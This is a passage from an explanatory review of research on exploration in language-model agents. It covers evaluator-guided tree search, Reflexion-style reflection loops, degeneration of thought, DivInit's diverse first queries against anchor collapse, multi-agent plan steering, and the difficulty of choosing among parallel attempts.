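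In the main comparison, MutaGReP's tree search used a score that counts the different functions and classes in a plan. This score can mislead because a plan can raise it by naming more of them. Khan and colleagues compared it with a language model's ratings of whether each plan would fulfill the request. Choosing plans by the count produced slightly more overlap with the reference solutions. But when another judge compared the resulting programs with the reference code, it picked those from plans chosen by the model's ratings 65% of the time.

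An evaluator can also underrate a good branch. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 solve small crosswords and prune any grid with a clue that looked impossible to fill. It sometimes pruned correct grids because it did not recognize a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". Without pruning, the search found correct solutions to three crosswords that it had missed with pruning. But it wasted more time on hopeless grids and usually failed to return the solutions it found, so its overall results were worse.

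Better evaluation can be worth as much as more search. On the 200 web tasks, Koh and colleagues kept the search settings the same and changed only the evaluator:

| Evaluator | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment per page | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a smaller open model, 20 judgments | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgments | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

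Averaging many judgments reduces random error but cannot correct a mistake the evaluator makes every time. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead applies pessimism, a reinforcement learning principle that lowers an option's score when its value is uncertain. In its experiments, results kept improving as the number of samples grew. When a search aims for variety, however, the evaluator may also be uncertain about a rare but sound strategy, and pessimism would then lower that strategy's score along with the scores of options that exploit the evaluator's errors.

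## Do reflection loops find a new strategy or repair the old one?

In a reflection loop, an agent attempts a task, gets feedback, writes a note about what went wrong, and tries again with the note in its prompt. The loop usually builds on a single attempt, unlike a tree search, which keeps several options open. Finding a new strategy therefore depends on whether the feedback and the note lead the agent away from the one that failed.

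### The loop on one task

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built the best-known version, which repeats four steps without changing the model's weights:

1. An agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, it is a set of tests, a simple rule or another call to a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short reflection.
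4. The software resets the environment and starts a new attempt, with the last one to three reflections in the prompt.

In one task from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household simulations, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In its first attempt, the agent searched the drawers and then found both a mug and a lamp on desk 1. It picked up the mug, went to desk 2 to look for a lamp, and tried to use one that was not there. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. In its second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

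The note's diagnosis was mostly wrong. The agent picked up the mug first in the successful attempt too, so the order was not the problem. The agent succeeded because it now knew where the lamp was. It carried out its original plan with that added fact, so this was a repair rather than a new strategy.

### What Reflexion gained

The Reflexion agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over a series of trials. It reflected whenever it had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. When the researchers restarted the same agent at those points without a reflection, it stopped improving after six or seven trials. On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 91% of the programming problems with Reflexion and 80% without it. These scores are now dated, and the HumanEval comparison gave GPT-4 several tries at each problem with Reflexion but only one without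 it.

Reflexion failed on WebShop, the simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues gave the agent 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improving and its reflections were not useful. They concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that require a lot of diversity and exploration. Their explanation is that the agent can see which actions are possible in ALFWorld, but in WebShop it has to think of a search query that the site's search engine will interpret correctly. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the agent more varied queries.

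### Outside feedback and self-judgment

Feedback can come from outside the model, as when software runs a test, or from the model's own opinion of its work. Shinn and colleagues separated the two on 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust:

| Agent writes and runs tests | Agent writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

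Reflection helped only when the agent had test results to reflect on. Without them, it could not tell whether a program already worked, and its edits lowered the score. Each of these effects was eight points, which is only four problems. Reflection also needs good tests. On MBPP, Reflexion scored 77%, while GPT-4 alone scored 80%. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

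A loop can also appear to benefit from reflection when the gain comes from stopping at the right time. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time and a reliable checker ends the loop at the first success, the loop succeeds within three attempts 78% of the time without any reflection. To exclude this effect, *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) allowed a single round of reflection and gave the model no hint about whether its answer was right. Accuracy rose on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and fell on HotPotQA. Reflection was more often harmful when the model's first answers were already reliable.

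*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) cites three earlier studies as evidence that models cannot correct their reasoning without outside feedback. In its own experiments, revision on objective tasks behaved like generating another answer, since the prompt contained no new information. On subjective tasks, revision flattened the distribution of answers. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the explanation that the same parameters produce both the answer and the critique, so the critique has the same blind spots.

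### Why a loop can narrow the search

A fresh attempt depends only on the task x. In many loops, the second attempt also depends on the first attempt y_1, its feedback f_1 and the reflection r_1:

p(y_2 | x, y_1, f_1, r_1).

The first attempt is often the longest part of this prompt, and the instructions may ask for an edit. Reflexion's programming prompt, for example, includes the previous program and an instruction to apply the necessary changes. Suppose an agent has halved the matplotlib figure's value after loading, and a test still gets 400 instead of 200. The smallest change that passes the test is to halve the value again. The agent could instead investigate why the saved value was wrong, but it would then have to abandon its existing patch.

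*Self-Contrast* (2024) tested how strongly a first answer affects a revision. GPT-3.5 evaluated and revised solutions to GSM8K problems, some its own and some from the weaker Llama-2-70B. Final accuracy was 8.4% lower when the first answer came from Llama-2-70B. The study concluded that models tend to trust an earlier response instead of looking for its errors.

Keeping the earlier attempt can still be worthwhile. In the running example, strategy A never works, B works 80% of the time, and a fresh attempt uses B only 5% of the time, so ten independent attempts succeed 34% of the time. Suppose a loop starts the same way, moves from A to B with a fixed probability after each failure, and stays with B once it gets there:

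| Chance of moving to B after a failure | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 86% |

A reflection loop does much better than fresh attempts if the feedback makes the agent more likely to change strategy, and much worse if seeing the old attempt keeps the agent on its old strategy.

### Degeneration of thought

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) named the second outcome "degeneration of thought", meaning that once a model has become confident in an answer, reflection no longer produces new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. The researchers had models reflect for five rounds, marked by hand whether each round disagreed with the one before, and found that it rarely did.

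In one of their examples, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius, and the task is to count its turns. The answer is 4, because the circle makes one extra turn by traveling around the other. The model divided one circumference by the other and answered 3. When it reflected, it concluded that it had understood the problem, used the right formula and calculated correctly, and it did not reconsider its strategy.

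The proposed remedy was a debate in which one agent has to disagree with the other and a third acts as judge. On 200 arithmetic questions with misleading intuitive answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 26.0% |
| Self-reflection | 27.5% |
| Chain of thought | 28.0% |
| Self-consistency | 29.5% |
| Debate | 37.0% |

The study also reports a diversity score of 49.7 for debate and 19.3 for self-reflection. The score is 100 minus the Self-BLEU between two translations of a sentence, so it measures differences in wording, which are unsurprising when an agent is told to disagree. The accuracy gain is better evidence of new ideas, but the models date from 2023, and groups of agents that must agree on a result can converge, as they did in the work on research proposals.

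### Making ideas bolder

Asking a model to make its ideas bolder does not necessarily make them more diverse. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o generate ideas for new products under $50 for college students. In one experiment, they instructed an agent to make each of 100 ideas bolder, then to do the same with the results.

The researchers measured diversity by the average embedding distance between ideas:

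| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, given random customer personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, given random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, each idea made bolder twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

Many of the revised ideas gained similar features, particularly scents. The agent revised each idea separately, so nothing discouraged it from making the same addition to all of them. When prompted for boldness, the model seems to have had only a few ways to supply it. Random personas and constraints worked better, probably because they gave the model different starting points.

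These scores do not measure how many distinct product ideas were lost. In an earlier comparison between students and GPT-4, Terwiesch and colleagues rephrased all the ideas in one style to check the effect of wording, and 80% to 90% of the gap in diversity remained. They report no such check for the bolder ideas, although the repeated scents suggest a real loss of variety. The experiment also gave the agent no outside feedback, so it is weak evidence about loops that learn from failed tests.

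### Reflection within a single answer

Much of a reasoning model's long chain of thought looks like reflection. According to *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" often mark the points where a model starts to check a result or try another path. These passages can also become redundant loops of checking.

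Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often such passages change the answer. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that reached a candidate final answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as one reflection.

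More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of each model's tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where there was less to correct.

The 2% figure understates how often reflection corrects a wrong answer, because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. The more useful rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model later corrects. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this for one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On subsets of MATH and GSM8K and a set of AMC problems, the paper's figures imply that the model corrected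 about 10 of 33 wrong first answers. It corrected 1 of 18 on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025. On 9 of the 50 MATH problems, it also reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

None of these counts measures strategies. A model that solves a problem by algebra and confirms the answer by geometry has used two approaches, but Kang and colleagues would record the geometric check as a reflection that changed nothing. Their definition also excludes any change of approach before the first candidate answer.

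### Switching too soon

Some reasoning models have the opposite problem before they reach an answer: they switch between lines of thought too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examined two open models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on hard mathematics problems. Both switched more often on harder problems and in wrong answers, and sometimes dropped a promising line before developing it, which the study calls underthinking. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found the same pattern and argues that switching is harmful only when it is hasty and frequent.

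A model might switch strategies often because the problem is hard and its current approach isn't working. Liang and colleagues had human annotators label chains of thought from a range of models, and found that models that changed direction more often and proposed more answers also tended to be more accurate. This finding and the earlier one can both be true, because the earlier one compares right and wrong answers from the same model, while this one compares different models. Neither shows what would happen if a particular model switched more or less.

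In a single chain of thought, a model might leave several approaches unfinished, then settle on the first one that gives an answer and use the rest of its tokens to confirm it. The number of times a model writes "Alternatively" is therefore a poor measure of how many strategies it has seriously tried.

### Leaving a failed approach behind

The most direct remedy is to start again without the failed attempt. This keeps the old text from influencing the next attempt, but it also discards everything the agent learned. In Shinn and colleagues' experiments on HotPotQA, plain retries at a temperature of 0.7 solved none of the questions that the agent had failed on the first trial. Starting again is useful only if the model has a reasonable chance of choosing a different approach.

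A developer can instead keep part of the record. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier method that consistently improved accuracy by showing the model its previous final answer without the reasoning and asking the question again. The equivalent for an agent might be to keep its observations and discard its plans. In the mug task, the note "the lamp is on desk 1" would have been enough.

Another remedy is to tell the model which strategies it may not use. For matplotlib, the prompt might be: "Two attempts corrected the value after loading, and both failed. Do not change any code that runs after loading. Find another cause." This rules out a whole idea, while a ban on exact repeats would not. PlanSearch uses a weaker form when it asks the model to suppose its plan is wrong.

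The evidence on exclusions is mixed. Asking for a different method worked well in the expert-mask study, but the earlier solutions shown to the model were mostly correct, so it did not have to recover from a failure. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task with rules against copying existing material. The models named the right rule in their reflections, such as "do not copy", but still broke it in their next outputs. The study suggests that rehearsing the forbidden material may anchor the model to it. Some agents in OdysseyArena similarly repeated invalid actions despite explicit feedback.

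Excluding a strategy after one failure can also be a mistake, because a sound strategy can fail through poor execution. Suppose exactly one of two strategies is sound, and each is equally likely to be that one. If a sound strategy works 80% of the time, one failure lowers the chance that the failed strategy is sound from 50% to 17%. If it works only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%, so another attempt may be worthwhile.

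The third remedy deletes part of the reasoning when a model gets stuck. When a chain of thought reaches the maximum length without a final answer, Liang and colleagues delete the earliest 20% and let the model continue from the rest. A second version also looks for any 15-word phrase that occurs more than once, cuts the text at the phrase's first occurrence and lets the model continue from there.

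| Model | Average accuracy without cutting | With cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71.0% | 72.9% |
| 32 billion parameters | 82.1% | 83.5% |

These averages cover eight benchmarks, and some of the individual gains are small. On AIME 2024, for example, the smaller model solved one more problem out of 30. Both models had also received extra training that rewarded diverse reasoning, so it is unclear whether cutting the oldest text would help an ordinary model. Cutting also gives a stalled run more room to write, and the researchers do not compare it with raising the length limit. They did not count how many of the continued runs used new strategies. Cutting might remove the original commitment to an approach, but it keeps the recent text in which the model got stuck.

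### Refinement or parallel attempts?

A developer with a budget of five attempts can run them separately or let each one learn from the last. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. In the sequential condition, each attempt after the first received a summary of the previous one. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and these are their average scores:

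| Method | No tests available | Tests available, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five parallel attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five sequential attempts | 69.3% | 87.1% |

Without tests, the model chose the best of its parallel attempts, while refinement returned the last attempt. Refinement scored only about a point higher than a single attempt, and slightly lower with GPT-5.4. With tests, each new attempt also received the previous attempt's result, and refinement solved more tasks than parallel attempts with all three models. With ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 again did better with parallel attempts when it had no tests (73.6% to 71.6%) and with refinement when it had them (93.1% to 88.7%).

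The study also reports a higher pass@1 for parallel attempts when tests are available, 82.0% against 76.9%. That comparison is hard to interpret because the parallel pass@1 equals the parallel pass@5 for every model. It appears to be the score after the tests have picked the best attempt, rather than the success rate of a single run.

These results seem to conflict with Dong and Shigida's, where independent solutions beat a long agent run. But Dong and Shigida's agent carried its whole history forward, whereas Wang, Zhu and colleagues started each attempt afresh with a summary. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also compared methods at an equal number of attempts, while Dong and Shigida compared them at equal cost. Finally, Wang, Zhu and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests, which give more reliable feedback than an agent usually has.

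The researchers did not classify the strategies in the refined attempts, but they examined a related method in which the agent also rewrites its own instructions and tools between attempts. On Terminal-Bench, most of these rewrites recorded specific fixes. After one failed build, for example, the new instructions gave the right version of a program to install and allowed more time for the build. These changes helped most when the agent already knew the general solution but had run out of time, and a core group of hard tasks remained unsolved.

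The same method produced a clearer change of approach in a game from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its notes, it tried one combination of wheel positions after another and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote a program to match the symbols and cleared all six levels in 256 actions. The program got the agent out of its failed approach by giving it a new way to read the screen, which revising its notes had not done. The researchers chose this game for its large difference in results, so it does not show how often such a change occurs.

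## Do these methods widen what acting agents try?

Because an agent's prompt includes the results of its earlier actions, two agents that open the same file or run the same search are likely to take similar second steps. Wording their searches differently may not prevent this, since a search engine can return the same documents for both queries.

An agent's attempts can also take much more compute than sampled solutions to a mathematics problem. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 11,000 runs of agents that build and train machine learning models. The runs took 264,000 GPU-hours, or 24 each on average. A developer with enough compute to sample hundreds of short solutions may have enough for only a few runs like these.

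Irreversible actions are a problem for parallel attempts, as they are for tree search. Four shopping agents working on one request could place four orders, so each attempt needs its own copy of the environment or has to stop before taking an irreversible action.

### Anchor collapse

In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching. At each turn, an agent either sends a query and reads the top ten documents or gives its answer. Ordinary parallel sampling runs several agents on one question at the same temperature. The researchers found that these agents often send nearly the same first query, retrieve overlapping documents and fail together, a pattern they call anchor collapse.

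The difference between two queries was measured by their Jaccard distance, the share of their distinct words that appear in only one of them. With four copies of Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 1, the average distance between first queries was typically about 0.2. On GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, those that all four agents failed clustered at low distances and high document overlap. First queries were more often varied on questions that at least one agent answered correctly. This pattern alone does not show that similar queries cause failure, because a hard question may also suggest only one obvious query.

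One GAIA question asks which NASA award supported R. G. Arendt's work in a paper linked from a *Universe Today* article. Each of the four agents put the journalist's name, the date, the website, Arendt's name and "NASA award" into one long query, then found the same award number, which belonged to a different paper.

### How DivInit chooses the first queries

The researchers' remedy, DivInit, changes only the first turn:

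1. In a single call, the model lists 16 queries that approach the question from different angles.
2. The software picks the two queries that are furthest apart.
3. It adds queries one at a time until it has four, using the rule below.
4. It starts one agent from each chosen query, and the agents then work separately as usual.

If C is the list of candidates, S is the set already chosen and q is the question, the next query is the candidate c in C but not in S with the highest value of

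(1 − λ) min_{s∈S} d(c, s) − λ d(c, q).

Here d is the Jaccard distance. The first term favors a query far from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen. The second favors a query worded like the question, and λ balances the two. In the main experiments λ was 0, so only the distance between queries mattered.

Suppose the question is "Which river runs through the city where Marie Curie was born?" and the model lists four queries:

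| Query | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Distance from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Marie Curie birthplace | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| B: Marie Curie birthplace city | 0.25 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C: where was Marie Curie born | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.89 |
| D: river in Curie home city | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0 |

The software starts with C and D. They share only the word "Curie" among nine distinct words, so their distance is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. If it needs a third query, it adds B, which scores 0.71, rather than A, which scores 0.67 because of its distance from C.

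The first two choices are sensible because one searches for the birthplace and the other searches for the river directly. The third repeats the birthplace search in different words. The rule avoids choosing near-copies such as A and B together but, like the other word-overlap scores, it can count a paraphrase as a new idea.

### What DivInit gained

Murali and colleagues tested five open models with up to eight turns per agent. The multi-hop questions each require several facts from Wikipedia. For the open-web questions, which come from GAIA and two other benchmarks, the agents searched the live web. These are the pass@4 scores:

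| Model | Multi-hop, ordinary sampling | Multi-hop, DivInit | Open web, ordinary sampling | Open web, DivInit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.0% | 27.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 36.6% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6% | 46.0% | 25.9% | 30.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.0% | 34.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.0% | 50.2% | 28.2% | 31.7% |

The open-web columns are averages of the three benchmark scores. For Qwen3-8B with DivInit, the paper reports a lower average, 28.2%, which does not match its scores on the separate benchmarks.

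The multi-hop gains are well above the variation between repeated runs, which was about one percentage point. DivInit also uses fewer model calls, because one call replaces the four agents' separate first turns. With eight turns per agent, it makes 29 calls, compared with 32 under ordinary sampling. The researchers conclude that the gain grows with model size, but only the Qwen results support this. Gemma's multi-hop gain was 6.0 points for the smaller model and 5.2 for the larger one.

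Raising the temperature did not produce the same benefit. Murali and colleagues ran ordinary sampling with Qwen3-8B at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The score tended to rise with temperature but leveled off below DivInit's score at a temperature of 1.

Asking for a list of queries was not enough by itself either. When Qwen3-8B listed only four queries and the agents used all of them, pass@4 was 50.6% on HotPotQA and 26.5% on GAIA, almost the same as with ordinary sampling. With eight queries to choose from, the scores rose to 55.8% and 30.0%, and longer lists did not improve them further. In a separate test on GAIA, choosing four of the 16 queries at random scored 27.2%, compared with 34.0% for the distance rule. When the rule also gave some weight to similarity to the question, its score fell to between 30% and 31%.

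Both comparisons suggest that most of the benefit came from generating extra queries and discarding the similar ones. However, the size of the effect on GAIA is uncertain, because the same version of DivInit scored about 30% in two other tests in the paper, and a four-point difference is only about four of the 103 questions.

### Why later turns mattered less

Murali and colleagues also tried choosing varied queries at later turns. On HLE, a set of difficult exam questions, Qwen3-8B scored 13.9% when they varied only the first turn and between 11.1% and 13.5% when they varied more turns. Varying more turns gave no consistent gain on the other open-web benchmarks. They explain that once agents have read different documents, their later searches continue to differ without further intervention.

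The supporting evidence is a correlation of about 0.4 between the distance among first queries and the distance among all queries in the run. Part of that correlation is built in, because the whole run includes the first queries. Varying later queries may also do harm, because after the first turn the best query often follows up on something the agent has just read, and a rule that favors distance could reject it.

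### Different queries or different strategies?

The distances in the study compare words, so they cannot show how many strategies the agents used. For example, on the NASA question, three agents using DivInit expressed the same idea in different words. They searched for the funding source of Arendt's research, the grant number of his work, and the award number of the research in the article, and all three found the correct award number. The fourth agent tried a different strategy, looking for the linked paper first, and gave the wrong number.

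Rewording a query can help a search agent even when it adds no new strategy, because the search engine may return different documents. Rewording a mathematics solution does not bring in new evidence in this way.

Another case from the study comes closer to a change of approach. The question was how many articles *Nature* published in 2020 would be wrong if all of them relied on statistical significance with an average p-value of 0.04. All four ordinary agents began by searching for the number of articles. Two found it, 1,002, but then miscalculated. One DivInit agent first searched for examples of incorrect significance claims, later found the same number, and multiplied it by 0.04 to reach the expected answer of 41. The researchers credit its first query with framing the problem correctly, but chance could also explain the result, since the other three DivInit agents never gave a valid answer.

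Agents that find better evidence may still misuse it. One question asked for the setting named in the first scene heading of a *Doctor Who* script. Three of the four DivInit agents retrieved the heading, "THE CASTLE". Two of them answered with the episode title instead, and the evaluation marked the third wrong for not using capitals.

Murali and colleagues studied only search, with models of at most 12 billion parameters. They did not test whether coding agents or agents that use other tools collapse in the same way.

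### Changing plans during a run

DivInit separates agents only once. Another option is to have each agent write a strategy before acting and keep it in the prompt at every step. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chose written strategies that were far apart, much as DivInit chooses queries, but used them to train the model. Its results therefore do not show what the same procedure would achieve without training.

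*ExComm* (2026) describes a system that keeps intervening while four agents work. Each agent maintains a plan and a document of the facts it believes. The system repeats this cycle:

1. Each agent completes one item of its plan and updates its facts.
2. One component looks for contradictions among the four sets of facts and uses tools to check which claim is right. It sends the result only to the agents involved, who add it to their notes without deleting what they believed before.
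3. Another component reads all four plans and looks for plans that are too similar or plausible routes that no agent is trying. It can send each agent one instruction to change its plan, and the agent has to follow it.

Suppose all four plans for the matplotlib bug involve editing the code that runs after loading. The second component could instruct one agent to trace how the saved value was produced. The agents never see one another's plans, so they are less likely to copy the most convincing one.

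Variety may also help the system find errors. Language models labeled the mistakes of four parallel agents and found that another agent held a contradictory belief in 71.5% of cases on AIME and 67.0% on GAIA. Agents on different routes are more likely to disagree when one of them is wrong, and the system can then check the points on which they disagree.

The researchers added the components one at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a majority vote over the four answers:

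| System | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, GAIA Level 3 | Errors later corrected, AIME 2024 | Errors later corrected, GAIA Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent agents | 65.3% | 9.0% | 32.6% | 9.7% |
| With fact checking that overwrites beliefs | 68.3% | 8.0% | 33.5% | 12.0% |
| With corrections added as notes | 71.4% | 9.3% | 33.6% | 13.3% |
| With changes to plans | 72.5% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 25.6% |

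Changing the plans made the largest difference on GAIA Level 3, the hardest part of that benchmark. On AIME 2024, the gain of 1.1 points is about one more correct answer in three runs of 30 problems. The component that changes plans was always added last, so the experiment did not test it without the fact checking.

The full system with four agents also outperformed eight independent agents, at a lower cost. It averaged 46.2% across two years of AIME and the three levels of GAIA, while the independent agents averaged 44.7%.

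The evidence that the trajectories became more varied is weaker. The researchers report a diversity score of 60.5 for their system and 53.0 for agents that debate, but the score is 100 minus Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. They give no score for independent agents or for their own system without the changes to plans. The accuracy results support the mechanism, but the study does not show whether the new plans led to new strategies.

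### Idea diversity in research agents

Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured something closer to strategy. Their agents worked on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. One task is to build a model that detects threats, insults and other abuse in online comments. An agent begins with up to five ideas, writes a program for each, and fixes and improves the programs through a tree search.

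To measure diversity, the researchers identified the kind of model each initial idea proposed, such as a decision-tree method or a neural network designed for images. They calculated the entropy of these choices in bits, so an even split among four types scores 2. Unlike text-based scores, this measure is unaffected by wording, but it also misses differences in how the agent prepares the data or tests the model.

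Across six language models and several agent frameworks, the entropy of agents' initial ideas had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of attempts that earned a Kaggle medal. The diversity of ideas depended on the framework as well as the model. With OpenAI's o3, decision-tree methods and image networks made up 70% of the initial ideas in the AIDE framework, while the four most common types made up 68% in the AIRA-greedy framework.

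The correlation is hard to interpret for two reasons. The agents fell into two groups, with stronger models scoring higher on both diversity and performance, so general ability could explain part of the relationship. The entropy also appears to combine ideas from many tasks, since five ideas can have an entropy of at most 2.32 bits and the reported values run from about 2.5 to 4.5. An agent that always used decision trees for tables and image networks for pictures would therefore score as diverse without trying a second approach on any task.

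A second measure counts the distinct model types among the first five ideas for each task, which avoids the problem of combined tasks. Average counts ranged from about two to four and also correlated with performance.

The researchers then changed the diversity directly, using DeepSeek-R1 in two frameworks on 22 of the tasks, with ten runs each. The normal agents had three features that encourage variety:

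- The prompt for each new idea included descriptions of the earlier ones.
- The prompt asked for one simple idea, then two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones.
- The instructions told the model to vary its solutions.

To make the agents less diverse, the researchers removed the last two features and used the descriptions of earlier ideas to ask for similar ones. The agents then performed worse, both in medals and on other measures.

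This experiment is the best evidence that the variety of an agent's initial ideas affects its results, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. But the change also removed the request for advanced ideas, so the agents may have done worse partly because their ideas were simpler. And because the experiment compared normal agents with agents told to repeat themselves, it shows that suppressing variety is harmful, but not that adding variety to a normal agent would help.

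Later work supports the broader point that ideas matter. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) kept the program that runs experiments the same but replaced its own ideas with ideas from separate systems, and the results changed. Their system develops ideas through operations such as making an analogy or linking two unrelated concepts, but they did not find that these operations consistently produced better ideas than free-form revision.

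### Choosing among finished attempts

Most of DivInit's results are pass@4 scores, but a user without an answer key has to choose one attempt. Choosing can be hard for programming tasks, where two attempts may change different files and each may come with a long record of commands.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested this on tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one to four attempts raised the chance that at least one was correct by about half on average. They then compared this upper limit with several ways of choosing:

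- The agent judged separately whether each attempt was correct.
- The agent compared two attempts at a time and kept the better one.
- The system returned the most common answer.

All three methods fell short of the upper limit, and some got worse as the number of attempts grew. Li and colleagues call this shortfall the verification gap. They score the separate judgments only on correct attempts, so an agent that approved everything would score well. The other two methods better indicate what a user would receive.

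Using GPT-5 as a stronger judge did not close the gap. It generally judged the agents' attempts less accurately than the agents themselves did, and sometimes rejected correct work even when there was only one attempt. The researchers suggest that models can more easily evaluate solutions that follow their own way of reasoning. If so, unusual strategies could be especially hard for an outside judge to assess, but the study did not compare common strategies with rare ones.

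The problem was less severe for DivInit's search agents. Murali and colleagues used AggAgent, a method in which a language model examines the parallel attempts and produces one answer. Averaging their results over the five multi-hop benchmarks gives these scores:

| Model | At least one of four correct, ordinary | At least one of four correct, DivInit | Single final answer, ordinary | Single final answer, DivInit |
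|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 46.2% | 30.8% | 34.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.0% | 34.0% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.0% | 50.2% | 35.4% | 40.3% |

After a final answer was chosen, about half of the gain remained for Qwen3-8B and nearly all of it for the two Gemma models. The single-answer score was roughly 73% to 85% of the upper limit with or without DivInit, so the more varied attempts were not consistently harder to choose between. Choosing is probably easier for these questions than for patches or long plans, because the answers are short and factual.

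### Evidence on software agents

For software agents, the most useful evidence would be a count of the distinct repair strategies in repeated attempts at the same bug, checked against human labels. None of the 2026 studies described here provides such a count. They measure where agents look or describe how the agents divide their effort.

*SWE-Replay* (2026) starts new attempts from steps in earlier ones, favoring steps that lead to neglected parts of the code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, agents using this method reached rarely visited files more often than agents making ordinary repeated attempts. Both were about equally likely to visit the most popular files.

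In one example, the bug report pointed to message.py. In ordinary attempts, the agent kept returning to that file, but with the new method it also explored utils.py and fixed the bug there. This resembles anchor collapse, with the bug report as the anchor. An agent working on the matplotlib bug could get stuck in the same way if the report led it to the display code.

The files an agent works in are only a rough guide to its strategy, because two agents can make the same mistake in different files or fix the same function in different ways. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PhoenixRepair* that software agents consider too few places to edit and try too few repairs at each place. Starting agents in different files would address only the first problem.

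*SwarmResearch* (2026) describes how the range of approaches narrows. In its system, one agent directs groups of four to eight coding agents on open-ended problems. With little guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 first explored several approaches, then assigned agents to improve the best few, and eventually put them all on one. It very rarely combined work from different branches.

The researchers then told the directing agent not to settle on one approach, and to return to the original starting point and look for new ones when progress stalled. They also told it not to dictate specific ideas to the other agents. This helped only partly, as the directing agent still struggled to identify what was limiting the current solutions and to give each coding agent a different problem to work on.
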